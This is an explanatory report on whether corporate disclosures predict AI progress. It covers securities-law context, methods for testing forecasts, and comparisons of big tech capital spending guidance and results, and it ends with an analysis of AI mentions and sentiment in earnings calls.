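# Corporate transcripts and filings as leading indicators of AI progress

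## Corporate sources and how to test whether they predict anything

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before an outcome and improves forecasts of it. Building permits are a standard example. Builders need them before starting work, so permits tend to rise before construction does. People who forecast AI progress look for similar signals in what companies publish. A few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose models. These companies and the firms that supply their chips and data centers discuss their plans in public, sometimes with legal penalties for lying. The predictive value of these statements depends on the document and the outcome being forecast.

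### The documents and the law behind them

An earnings call is the quarterly conference call in which a listed company's executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Finance and investor-relations staff usually draft the opening remarks, which averaged about 3,000 words in the annual-results calls studied in *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (Matera, 2025). US law doesn't generally require companies to announce earnings, hold calls or issue guidance (a company's public forecast of its own revenue, costs or spending), according to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a rule proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. But investors expect companies to do these things. Larger companies put out an earnings release with about 92% of their quarterly and annual reports, and smaller ones with 56%.

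The law does govern who receives a company's disclosures and whether they are honest. Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, bars a company from giving analysts material information that it withholds from the public. Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, covers earnings releases and guidance. Investors who sue under it must show that the speaker misled them knowingly or recklessly, which is hard, but a successful class action can be very expensive.

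Keynotes and livestreams are less regulated than filings. Executives and marketing staff prepare them for developers, customers and the press, once a year or whenever there is a product to show. No rule requires a company to hold one or file a transcript. A false claim can still lead to a fraud suit if it misleads investors, or a consumer-protection case if it misleads buyers. Vague enthusiasm about what a model will soon do rarely leads to either.

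The 10-K is the annual report that US listed companies have had to file with the SEC since 1935. Managers, accountants and lawyers write it, chiefly for investors. It contains audited accounts, a description of the business, management's discussion of results and a section on risks. The chief executive and chief financial officer certify it personally, and a false statement of material fact in it exposes the company to liability under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act as well as Rule 10b-5. A shorter quarterly report, the 10-Q, has been compulsory since 1970. Cao, Liu and colleagues point out in *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies* that neither form has explicit rules for reporting on AI. A company therefore largely chooses what to tell investors about its AI work, which leaves room for AI washing, in which a company overstates its AI use or products.

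Companies may start reporting less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting them replace their three 10-Qs a year with one half-year report, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described this as a proposal in late November. Large companies would probably keep holding quarterly earnings calls. The UK dropped its quarterly reporting requirement in 2014, and fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015, according to research the SEC cites.

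A company files an S-1, or prospectus, before it sells shares to the public in the United States. Its executives, lawyers and bankers write the S-1 for prospective shareholders and usually amend it several times. A false statement is more dangerous to the company here than in any other document, because Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers recover losses from the company for an untrue or missing material fact without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. "Gun-jumping" rules also restrict what the company may communicate outside the prospectus while it prepares to list. The SEC's chairman said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to these rules, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). Under the current rules, a company that goes quiet before its offering may simply be following its lawyers' advice, so its silence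 is weak evidence for a forecaster. Future filings by newly listed AI companies could also disclose less. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026) describes a plan to exempt new public companies from the SEC's fullest disclosure rules for up to five years.

Recruiters and hiring managers continuously write job postings for applicants. Securities law does not require these postings, though some states, including California, require employers to list a pay range in them. A misleading posting rarely has consequences for the employer beyond wasted interviews. But the writer is trying to fill a job, not raise a share price, and so has one less reason to exaggerate. Postings have practical weaknesses because companies leave old ones up, hire people without advertising, and use one posting to fill several positions.

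### The safe harbor, and why risk factors protect the issuer

Few executives would make forecasts if every missed one could bring a lawsuit, so in 1995 Congress created a safe harbor, a statutory protection from liability, for "forward-looking statements". The definition in the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* includes projections of capital expenditure and management's plans for future products, the two kinds of statement AI forecasters most want.

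Under this protection, a company defeats a private suit over a forecast if it labeled the forecast as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make the result differ. It also wins if the forecast was immaterial, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. When a forecast is spoken, the speaker can warn that results may differ and refer listeners to a written document for the details instead of listing the factors aloud, which is why almost every earnings call starts with a standard disclaimer. A matching section of the U.S. Code applies the same protection under the Securities Exchange Act, the statute behind Rule 10b-5.

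The safe harbor covers only companies that already report to the SEC, and it protects them from private lawsuits but not from action by the SEC. It does not cover figures in financial statements or anything said in connection with an initial public offering. A company going public can instead use "bespeaks caution", an older judge-made doctrine under which adequate warnings can defeat a claim that a forecast was misleading. According to the law firm Venable's guide *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), both private and public companies can use this defense. It offers less certain protection than a statute because the exact standard differs between appeals courts, so a company about to list has good reason to keep numerical forecasts out of its prospectus.

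The safe harbor section also creates no duty to update. If an executive announces in January that a model will ship by summer and learns in March that it will not, the section does not require the company to say so. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a company still expects to keep an old promise that it has not corrected.

Risk factors, the passages in a filing that warn investors of things that could harm the company, supply the cautionary statements on which the safe harbor depends. Listing a danger gives the company a defense if it occurs, and omitting one may expose the company to a suit, so lawyers readily add risks and rarely want to delete them. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. He recalled that when the SEC extended the risk-factor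 requirement to annual reports in 2005, commissioners expected two or three pages on what worried management most. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage sections longer than fifteen pages by requiring companies to summarize them, but many companies kept the long section and added the summary.

So a mention of an AI risk in a 10-K is weak evidence that management expects it to happen. Much of the wording is boilerplate that could appear in almost any company's filing. Details specific to one company, or changes from last year's text, deserve more of a forecaster's attention. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, a large institutional investor, told the SEC that when a risk is common to whole industries, investors learn most from how a particular company is exposed to it.

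### Three outcomes, graded separately

Forecasters use these documents to predict three different things: capability releases, compute spending and safety commitments. For a capability release, they predict the date when outside users can first get a model or product with a specified ability. Compute spending is what companies pay for the computing power used to train and run AI models. A safety commitment involves two events, a company making a promise (to test models for dangerous abilities before release, for example) and later keeping or breaking it.

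A single accuracy score for corporate statements would hide important differences between kinds of claim. An executive could be reliable about spending and very unreliable about release dates. A company largely controls its own budget, so its spending forecast is partly a statement of intent, and audited accounts later show whether it was right. It has less control over research. A laboratory may fail to build a capability it promised, or build it and disappoint users who had understood the promise differently. Safety commitments are even harder to grade, because the evidence of compliance often comes from the company that made them, and a pledge to act once a model crosses some threshold may never be tested if no model crosses it.

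### From spending to capability

A spending forecast interests people who care mainly about what AI can do because spending affects capabilities. Companies buy chips and data centers, which provide the compute that developers use to train more capable models, though each step adds delay and uncertainty.

Most of the money appears in company accounts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly data centers, chips and networking equipment. An AI company that rents its computers may have little capex of its own, because the spending appears in its cloud provider's accounts. Getting from payment to working machines can take several months to several years, since it involves chip deliveries, construction and a connection to the power grid. Prices change in the meantime, so a given sum may buy more or less compute than planners assumed.

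The owner then divides the machines between training new models, running experiments, serving existing users and renting to outside customers, so training compute can grow much more slowly than spending. If, for example, spending rises by 50%, hardware prices rise by 10%, and the share of machines devoted to training falls from 40% to 30%, compute for training grows by about 2%.

Training takes weeks or months, testing follows, and the company may hold back the finished model. Better algorithms can also raise capability without new hardware. Causation runs in both directions, since a successful model attracts customers and investors whose money pays for the next data center. Spending and capability could therefore rise together even if spending follows capability. Safety commitments are not part of this chain, so a forecast of spending gives no direct information about them.

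### The test

A usable test starts with a statement and the date it became public. That date is often earlier than the formal filing. A study by Edward Li and K. Ramesh, which the SEC cites, found that share prices react to a quarterly report only when no earnings announcement came before it. The forecaster then defines the outcome in advance, precisely enough that two people would grade it the same way, such as "available to paying US customers by June 30" rather than "major progress in agents." The lead time is the interval between the signal becoming public and the outcome. A statement made the day before a launch may be accurate but come too late for anyone to use.

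The last step is to compare the signal with a naive forecast, a simple prediction that it must beat to be useful. For spending, the naive forecast might be that last year's growth continues; for releases, that the usual gap between models continues; for safety promises, that companies keep the same share as before. Forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. For example, if a company's spending grew by 40% last year to $50 billion, the naive forecast for this year is $70 billion. If January guidance is $80 billion and actual spending is $85 billion, guidance missed by $5 billion and the naive forecast by $15 billion, so guidance removed two-thirds of the error. One year proves little, so a real test averages the absolute errors over many companies and years.

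The naive forecast must also use the information available on the day of the guidance. If the company had issued its guidance in October, after spending $63 billion in nine months, anyone could have extended that pace to $84 billion for the full year without listening to the call.

Matera ran a demanding version of this comparison on 35,203 call transcripts from 5,370 companies. The baseline used more than 300 numerical measures of each company, and the models were tested on data they had not seen. To prevent lookahead bias (apparent success that comes from information unavailable at the time), Matera processed the transcripts with a language model trained only on text published before 2014. Adding the transcripts to the numerical measures improved predictions of later earnings. This is decent evidence that executives' talk contains information the numbers lack, though predicting earnings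 is very different from predicting model releases.

The study by Cao and colleagues shows why the comparison is necessary. Companies that discuss AI in their 10-Ks go on to have faster sales growth and higher capital investment. But larger, younger and more highly valued companies are also more likely to discuss AI, and a forecaster could have known all those traits without reading the AI passages. The association alone therefore does not establish how much those passages add to a forecast.

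### Weighing a signal

Many outcomes are yes-or-no events, and for these the tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount by which to change one's mind on new evidence. It is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal when the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it when the event is not.

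Suppose a phrase appears in executives' remarks in 60% of quarters that are followed by a model launch and 30% of quarters that are not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so seeing the phrase doubles the estimated odds of a launch. If a launch follows one quarter in five, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of one-third. In 100 quarters, the phrase would appear in 12 of the 20 followed by a launch and 24 of the 80 that are not, so a launch would follow 12 of its 36 appearances. When the phrase is absent, the chance of a launch drops to 8 in 64, or 12.5%.

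Although the phrase catches 60% of launches, a launch is still less likely than not after a company uses it. The phrase also reduces forecast error only slightly. A common measure of error for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with a launch counted as 1 and no launch as 0. In this example, always forecasting 20% gives a score of 0.160, and using the phrase perfectly lowers it to 0.150, an improvement of about 6%.

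The calculation needs all four counts: launches with and without the phrase, and quarters with no launch, again with and without the phrase. Articles about executives whose predictions came true supply only the first count, and articles about failed predictions mostly supply cases where the phrase appeared but no product followed. This is selection bias, the distortion that arises when a case's outcome affects whether it is collected. Ten famous hits could reflect a success rate of 90% or 2%, depending on how many other statements have been forgotten. Adding ten famous misses does not help, because the resulting 50% reflects the collector's choice to include ten of each. Measuring a success rate requires a rule that selects cases regardless of outcome, such as including every dated product promise that a given company made on its earnings calls over five years.

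## Capital spending guidance at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Capital spending guidance is the easiest corporate statement to check, because companies later report how much they spent. Most of the spending that matters for AI comes from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Together they spent $416 billion in 2025, up 66% from $251 billion in 2024, according to *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth annual review by the blog Platformonomics. Amazon's share includes warehouses and satellites, but most of the total went into data centers and the machines inside them.

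### The record since 2022

Meta has the most complete record, because its earnings releases have given a dollar range for every year in the period. Alphabet described its plans only in words until February 2025, when it forecast about $75 billion. Amazon usually gave no figure until the second half of the year, but in February 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts that the latest quarter's spending of $26.3 billion was a fair guide to the year ahead, which works out at about $105 billion. Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, and for most of the period it forecast only the next quarter. In April 2026 it gave a figure for that calendar year.

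The table includes every case in which one of the four companies gave a full-year dollar figure by April of that year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the 2026 rows show the July and October revisions.

| Company and year | First guidance | Later guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2022 | 29–34 | 30–34, 32–33 | 32.0 |
| Meta 2023 | 34–39 | 34–37, 30–33, 27–30, 27–29 | 28.1 |
| Meta 2024 | 30–35 | 30–37, 35–40, 37–40, 38–40 | 39.2 |
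| Meta 2025 | 60–65 | 64–72, 66–72, 70–72 | 72.2 |
| Alphabet 2025 | about 75 | 85, 91–93 | 91.5 |
| Amazon 2025 | about 105 | about 118, about 125 | 128 |
| Meta 2026 | 115–135 | 130–145, 135–145 | not yet in |
| Alphabet 2026 | 175–185 | 195–205, unchanged | not yet in |
| Amazon 2026 | 200 | 220, unchanged | not yet in |
| Microsoft 2026 | 190 | 175 (accounting change), 170 | not yet in |

Amazon's 2025 capital spending figure depends on whether it includes equipment obtained through finance leases, which company accounts treat much like purchases. *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) gives the $128 billion in the table, which excludes these leases and matches the cash measure Amazon uses for its guidance. Platformonomics includes them and reports $134.7 billion. A forecaster who compares guidance on one measure with a result on the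 other will find a 5% miss that comes only from the difference in definitions.

Meta's 2023 figures are the clearest case of a company spending less than it first forecast. In October 2022 Meta expected to spend $34–39 billion the following year. It trimmed the range two weeks later, when it announced layoffs. In February 2023 it cut the range again because it was switching to a cheaper data center design. It made another cut in July, citing savings on non-AI servers and delays to projects and deliveries that would push some spending into 2024. The final figure was $28.1 billion, $8.4 billion below the midpoint of the first range. Amazon also undershot that year, but by much less. In July 2023 it told analysts to expect slightly more than $50 billion, and it spent about $48 billion.

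Microsoft's quarterly capital spending has been both above and below its forecasts. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that the company spent $34.9 billion in the September 2025 quarter after predicting $30 billion. Microsoft forecast "over $40 billion" for the June 2026 quarter and spent $41 billion. It forecast over $50 billion for the following quarter and spent $45.2 billion.

### Guidance against a naive forecast

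Six of the cases in the table have both an early forecast and a final result. The naive forecast below is again that spending grows by the same percentage as in the previous year, and a positive error means the company spent more than forecast.

| Case | Result | Guidance midpoint | Error | Naive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2022 | 32.0 | 31.5 | +2% | 23.5 | +27% |
| Meta 2023 | 28.1 | 36.5 | −30% | 53.4 | −90% |
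| Meta 2024 | 39.2 | 32.5 | +17% | 24.6 | +37% |
| Meta 2025 | 72.2 | 62.5 | +13% | 54.8 | +24% |
| Alphabet 2025 | 91.5 | 75 | +18% | 85.6 | +6% |
| Amazon 2025 | 128 | 105 | +18% | 125 | +2% |

Capital spending guidance was off by an average of 16% of actual spending, about half the naive forecast's average error of 31%. The guidance was too low in five cases out of six. Meta's actual spending fell within its first published range in only one of four years.

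Much of guidance's advantage over the naive forecast comes from Meta in 2023, when extending the previous year's 67% jump in capex produced a forecast that was far too high. Without that case, the average error is 14% for guidance and 19% for the naive forecast, a much smaller gap. For Alphabet and Amazon in 2025, extending the trend from the previous two years was more accurate than the guidance given on earnings calls.

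The choice of naive forecast matters too. A forecaster who assumed that Meta would spend the same in 2023 as in 2022 would have been off by $3.9 billion, less than half the error of Meta's own first range. But the same rule would have missed by $33 billion in 2025. Meta's guidance was never as wrong as the worst of these simple rules, which may be its main value to a forecaster who doesn't know whether a boom will continue.

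Forecasts made late in the year are much more accurate but give little lead time. In October 2025 the midpoint of Meta's guidance was $71 billion, within 2% of actual spending. The guidance still added some information, since extending Meta's nine-month pace to the full year would have given only $67 billion.

### The 2026 revisions

Between the first round of 2026 calls and October, Amazon's forecast rose from $200 billion to $220 billion, or 10%. The midpoint of Alphabet's range rose from $180 billion to $200 billion, or 11%, and the midpoint of Meta's from $125 billion to $140 billion, or 12%. The combined total for the three companies rose by $55 billion, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

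The naive forecast, which repeats each company's 2025 growth, would have done equally well. It gives about $212 billion for Amazon, $159 billion for Alphabet and $133 billion for Meta. The total is $504 billion, almost exactly what the companies forecast. Measured against October's figures, guidance was closer for Alphabet and the naive forecast was closer for Amazon and Meta, but the absolute errors of the two methods add up to about the same amount.

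Microsoft needs separate treatment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists a January figure of "$140+ billion" for Microsoft beside the other companies' guidance, but that figure is an outside estimate. Microsoft first gave its own figure, $190 billion, on its April call, through chief financial officer Amy Hood. In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered the figure to $175 billion because it had lengthened the assumed life of its data centers, so some future leases would no longer count as capex. It told analysts that its investment plans had not changed. The only cut in expected investment came in October, when the figure went from $175 billion to $170 billion. Under April's accounting, that is a cut from $190 billion to $185 billion, or about 3%. The naive forecast for Microsoft, 56% growth on $118 billion, is $184 billion.

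Early guidance has often been too low, perhaps because executives don't know in January how strong demand will be or what chips will cost. Jassy cited higher memory chip prices as the main reason for Amazon's $20 billion increase. Executives may also start low and revise later because investors sometimes react badly to high spending forecasts. D'Innocenzio reports that Alphabet's shares fell sharply after it raised its forecast in July, and that Microsoft's rose partly because it announced no big increase. But Amazon's shares rose more than 9% after its own increase, so this incentive can't be very reliable.

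Full-year results will arrive early in 2027, and spending may fall short of the forecasts. Alphabet had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend $63 billion in the last quarter, 23% more than in the quarter before, to reach the bottom of its range. Meta needs to spend at least $49 billion, a 41% increase. Amazon is harder to judge because its forecast of $220 billion covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's figures, which imply that it had already spent about $180 billion, include finance leases.

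### When suppliers are late

Microsoft's October cut shows how a company can fail to spend money it intended to spend. Some of Microsoft's capacity comes from outside providers, including neoclouds, which specialize in renting out AI computers. Hood attributed the weak September quarter to late deliveries of this third-party capacity (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). She also said that demand still exceeded supply.

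Accounting probably magnifies the effect of such a delay on reported spending. Hood explained in April that Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins. If a provider hands over a finished site in January instead of September, Microsoft cannot record any of that value in September, even if the site was nearly complete. Spending then falls short of the guidance by the value of the whole contract, although the plan has slipped by only a few months. Microsoft now expects the late capacity in the second half of its fiscal year, January to June 2027, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*.

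The customer may have caused some of the delay. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) describes how IREN, a neocloud, moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and possibly to the end of February. IREN blamed supplier scheduling and a design change by a customer it did not name. CNBC separately reported that Microsoft had asked for a networking upgrade at IREN. CNBC and Bloomberg also reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds and had not decided which, if any, to drop. Supply problems may therefore not account for the whole $5 billion.

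Outsiders can sometimes check data center construction for themselves. After the October call, Business Insider used satellite images to look for the cause of the shortfall, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report on construction delays at Microsoft's partners. Someone who had studied similar images in August might have had an earlier signal than anything Microsoft published, since the company's July guidance for the quarter was still over $50 billion.

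Late deliveries change a forecast of the computers running by December 2026, because the missing machines cannot do any work that year, but they may hardly affect a forecast of Microsoft's total spending through mid-2027.

### Analysts' forecasts

Consensus forecasts of annual capex, which average Wall Street analysts' estimates, have fallen further short of actual spending than the companies' own guidance. Goldman Sachs noted in December 2025 that analysts had expected growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, and that actual growth exceeded 50% both times. By comparison, the first 2025 guidance from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon implied combined growth of 43%, and their actual growth was 72%.

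The same thing happened with forecasts for 2026. In December 2025, Goldman put the analyst consensus for that year at $527 billion, up from $465 billion in the autumn. Within two months, the companies' own forecasts, plus an outside estimate for Microsoft, came to about $645 billion. By October the companies expected $720–740 billion. Analysts had been raising their estimates after the companies raised guidance, so a forecaster who waited for the consensus to catch up would have lost months of lead time.

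Over shorter periods, company guidance and analysts' consensus are almost the same. *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $5.5B Capex Miss Hammers Neocloud Shares* (Scott, 2026) reports that Microsoft's capital spending in the September 2026 quarter was $5.5 billion below Wall Street's expectations. That implies a consensus of about $50.7 billion, close to Microsoft's guidance of "over $50 billion". Analysts had largely adopted the company's number, so their forecast was also too high. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter's $41 billion would have been slightly more accurate than either.

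Consensus forecasts may now be too high rather than too low. Vanguard charts 2026 spending of $777 billion by the largest cloud companies. Its text lists that figure with actual results, but it must be a forecast because the year isn't over. Vanguard probably covers nearly the same companies as Platformonomics, whose 2025 total for the four companies is also $416 billion. The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, including about $210 billion in the third quarter. Reaching $777 billion would take another $262 billion in the fourth quarter, but the companies' own guidance implies $205–225 billion. Some of the gap could be because some analysts had not yet removed the $15 billion of Microsoft leases from their forecasts.

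### From dollars to compute

Estimating how much computing power a budget will buy requires several adjustments, which can substantially raise or lower the estimate.

Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the September 2026 quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which last from seven to 40 years. Data centers provide no computing capacity until servers are installed, so a company building many new sites can spend heavily before its computing capacity grows much, and then add computers quickly once the buildings are ready.

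Short-lived assets, mostly processors, made up about half of Microsoft's capex in the September 2025 quarter and about three-quarters a year later. Spending on them rose 94%, from roughly $17.5 billion to $33.9 billion, while total capex grew by only 30%. A forecaster who looked only at total capex would have underestimated the growth in Microsoft's computing purchases.

The next adjustment is for prices. Microsoft's April forecast of $190 billion included about $25 billion for more expensive components, so the same equipment at the old prices would have cost $165 billion. Compared with the $118 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025, the calculation is:

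growth in dollars = 190 / 118 − 1 = 61%

growth at the old prices = 165 / 118 − 1 = 40%

About a third of the planned increase pays for higher prices and adds no capacity. The effect is proportionally larger for computing hardware alone. If two-thirds of the $190 billion goes to short-lived assets and the whole price increase falls on them, Microsoft is paying $127 billion for equipment that would previously have cost $102 billion, or about 25% more. Adjusting the September quarter for that rise reduces the 94% increase in short-lived spending to about 55%. This estimate is rough because Microsoft rounds its proportions and does not publish a price index for its purchases.

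Jassy's explanation of Amazon's increase has a similar implication. If memory prices accounted for all of the extra $20 billion, Amazon would be buying the same equipment it planned to buy in February. It would then be a mistake to raise a compute forecast by 10% because Amazon's capex forecast rose by 10%.

Better hardware has the opposite effect, because the same spending buys more compute. Microsoft says its own Maia 200 chip delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centers. Adjusting spending for prices but not for performance therefore makes growth look too slow.

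Leases complicate the total because some never enter capex. US accounting rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies commonly use 75% as the threshold. Microsoft used to assume that a data center lasts 15 years, so a 15-year lease covered its whole life. It now assumes 25 years, so the same lease on the same building covers 60% and can become an operating lease, which companies leave out of capex. This also exaggerates the rise in Microsoft's short-lived share, because some buildings are no longer in the total.

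Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected combined cost of $41 billion, so other investors pay for about $33 billion of construction that does not appear in Meta's capex. Meta will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Anyone estimating Meta's future compute from capex alone will miss capacity of this kind. Adding both the investors' spending and the lease payments to Meta's total would count the same capacity twice.

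The last adjustment is for delays. Alphabet took more than a year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to increase its infrastructure spending materially, even though it already ran data centers around the world. The wait is shorter once processors reach a finished site, and it is shrinking. Microsoft said in July 2026 that, in its largest regions, it had nearly halved the time between a chip's arrival and first use over the past year.

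Capex also measures what a company adds in a year rather than its total capacity. Microsoft said in July that it had added about a gigawatt of capacity in three months and was on track to roughly double its total in two years, which is about 41% a year. Its capex grew by 56% in 2025. Capacity can grow more slowly than capex because new equipment joins a large existing stock and some of it replaces old servers. But gigawatts measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work with the same power, so Microsoft's computing capacity should grow faster than 41% a year. How well compute predicts the abilities of AI models is a separate question, with its own evidence and naive forecasts.

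### Guidance for 2027

The companies have so far mostly described their 2027 spending without giving figures. On their October 2026 calls, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Microsoft expects spending growth to accelerate in the first half of calendar 2027, partly because of the late third-party capacity and higher memory and storage costs. Some of that growth will therefore come from spending delayed from 2026 and from higher prices.

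Words like these have reliably indicated the direction of spending but have been almost useless for predicting the size of the change. Alphabet also told analysts in October 2025 to expect a "significant increase" in 2026. Its first range, given three months later, implied that spending would nearly double, and its current range implies growth of about 119%.

Alphabet's contracts are stronger evidence of future spending than the adjectives in spending guidance, because backing out of a contract usually costs money. At the end of September, it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations, according to its October call. The purchase commitments alone are more than four times its expected capex for 2026. They cover several years and include inventory and energy as well as data center equipment, so dividing the total by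 a number of years would not give a usable capex forecast.

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, and the consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion. If spending grew in 2027 by the 75% that October guidance implies for 2026, it would reach nearly $1.3 trillion. That extrapolation may well be too high, because the companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, was about $62 billion over the twelve months to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. They can borrow, but they can't fund 75% annual growth from current profits for long.

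The companies could also change course quickly. Hood told analysts in July that most of Microsoft's capex now goes to processors with relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened. In late 2024, Microsoft slowed some construction, gave up leases and told investors that capex growth would ease, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. The first dollar figures for 2027 from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta should come with their annual results in January and February. Based on the record since 2022, a forecaster should expect the companies to exceed those figures by 10% to 20% if the boom continues, and should allow for a 30% shortfall if it does not.

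## Counting mentions of AI in earnings calls

Few companies publish dollar forecasts like those from Meta and Amazon. To get a signal from the thousands that don't, economists count words in earnings calls. They usually use a dictionary method, in which a program checks each sentence against fixed lists of words and counts the matches. This takes little computing power, and two people who run it on the same transcript get the same answer. But it matches words without regard to what the sentence means.

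### How the score works

Kalyani and Li (2026) scored the earnings calls of US listed companies from 2012 to the third quarter of 2025 for sentiment about AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published the results in May 2026 as *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* The researchers' program finds every sentence that contains a phrase such as "AI", "machine learning", "neural network" or "ChatGPT", then counts the positive and negative words in those sentences. It uses a word list that the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in 2011. They made the list for financial documents because general-purpose lists count words like "liability" as negative.

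The score for a call is:

AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words, in AI sentences) / all sentences in the call

Dividing by the length of the whole call means a company scores highly only if it is positive about AI and talks about it a lot. Here is an invented eight-sentence call by a retailer.

| Sentence | Mentions AI? | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales rose 6% this quarter. | no | | |
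| We are excited about the opportunities in AI. | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Our AI assistant has improved customer service. | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Delays held up one machine learning project. | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Store traffic was weak in March. | no | | |
| We opened four stores. | no | | |
| Margins were flat. | no | | |
| We will not buy any new servers this year. | no | | |

The AI sentences contain three positive words and one negative word, so the score is (3 − 1) / 8 = 0.25. The word "weak" doesn't count because it appears in a sentence about store traffic.

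Kalyani and Li call a company AI-positive in a given quarter if its score is more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above the average for the full sample period. If the average were 0.02 and the standard deviation 0.06, the threshold would be 0.08, and the retailer would pass easily even though it plans to buy no servers. The program skips the only sentence about investment because that sentence contains no AI phrase. A plain word count also handles negation badly. "AI has not yet produced strong gains" would score two points, for "strong" and "gains".

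### AI-positive companies and investment

The share of AI-positive companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% in the third quarter of 2025, as more companies discussed AI and more of those that did were positive about it. Using the accounts that companies file with the SEC, Kalyani and Li found that investment grew roughly 25 percentage points faster at AI-positive companies than at the rest in the first three quarters of 2025. From the start of 2024, AI-positive companies accounted for all the growth in listed companies' capital spending, while spending by the others shrank slightly. Research and development spending followed a similar pattern.

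AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to the growth of physical investment in 2025, but 10 of those points came from companies in the top 1% by assets. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, whose spending plans were already public in their guidance. Kalyani and Li say that many AI-positive companies did not increase investment significantly.

A group's total spending can hide how few of its members are spending more. Suppose 101 companies all talk positively about AI. One raises its investment from $100 billion to $150 billion, while the other 100 keep theirs flat at $1 billion each. The group's investment grows by 25%, but predicting higher spending for a randomly chosen company would be wrong 100 times out of 101.

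The comparison also gives a forecaster no lead time, because it matches a company's tone in a quarter with its investment in the same quarter. The passages that Kalyani and Li quote from Alphabet and Amazon even report capital spending for the quarter that had just ended. Companies that are building data centers talk a lot about AI, and this alone would produce an association between talk and investment.

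In 2023 the association was reversed, and AI-positive companies increased their investment less than others did. A forecaster who treated positive sentiment that year as a sign of faster investment would have got the direction wrong. The same large companies may be responsible, since Meta's capital spending fell by 12% in 2023. A smaller problem is that the threshold introduces lookahead bias, because it depends on average sentiment through 2025 and nobody could have calculated it in 2023.

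To test whether the score predicts investment, a researcher would have to forecast each company's investment over the following year, and check whether adding the score made the forecasts more accurate than past growth and company guidance alone, with the four giants excluded. Kalyani and Li wanted to find out whether AI explains the investment boom, and their evidence on that is good. They also concluded that AI would probably keep contributing to investment growth in 2026. That seems right, but by May all four giants had published spending forecasts for the year, which were larger and more precise than anything a sentiment score could suggest.

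### Two-thirds of calls mention AI

A simpler measure is the number of calls that contain the term "AI", regardless of tone. John Butters of the data company FactSet searches for the term in the calls of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. He counted 110 companies for the first quarter of 2023 (Butters, 2023, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Companies Citing “AI” on Q1 Earnings Calls*) and 337 three years later, or 68% of all calls (Butters, 2026, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*).

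| Quarter | Calls mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 110 |
| Q1 2024 | 214 |
| Q2 2024 | 212 |
| Q3 2024 | 212 |
| Q4 2024 | 241 |
| Q1 2025 | 210 |
| Q2 2025 | 292 |
| Q3 2025 | 306 |
| Q4 2025 | 334 |
| Q1 2026 | 337 |

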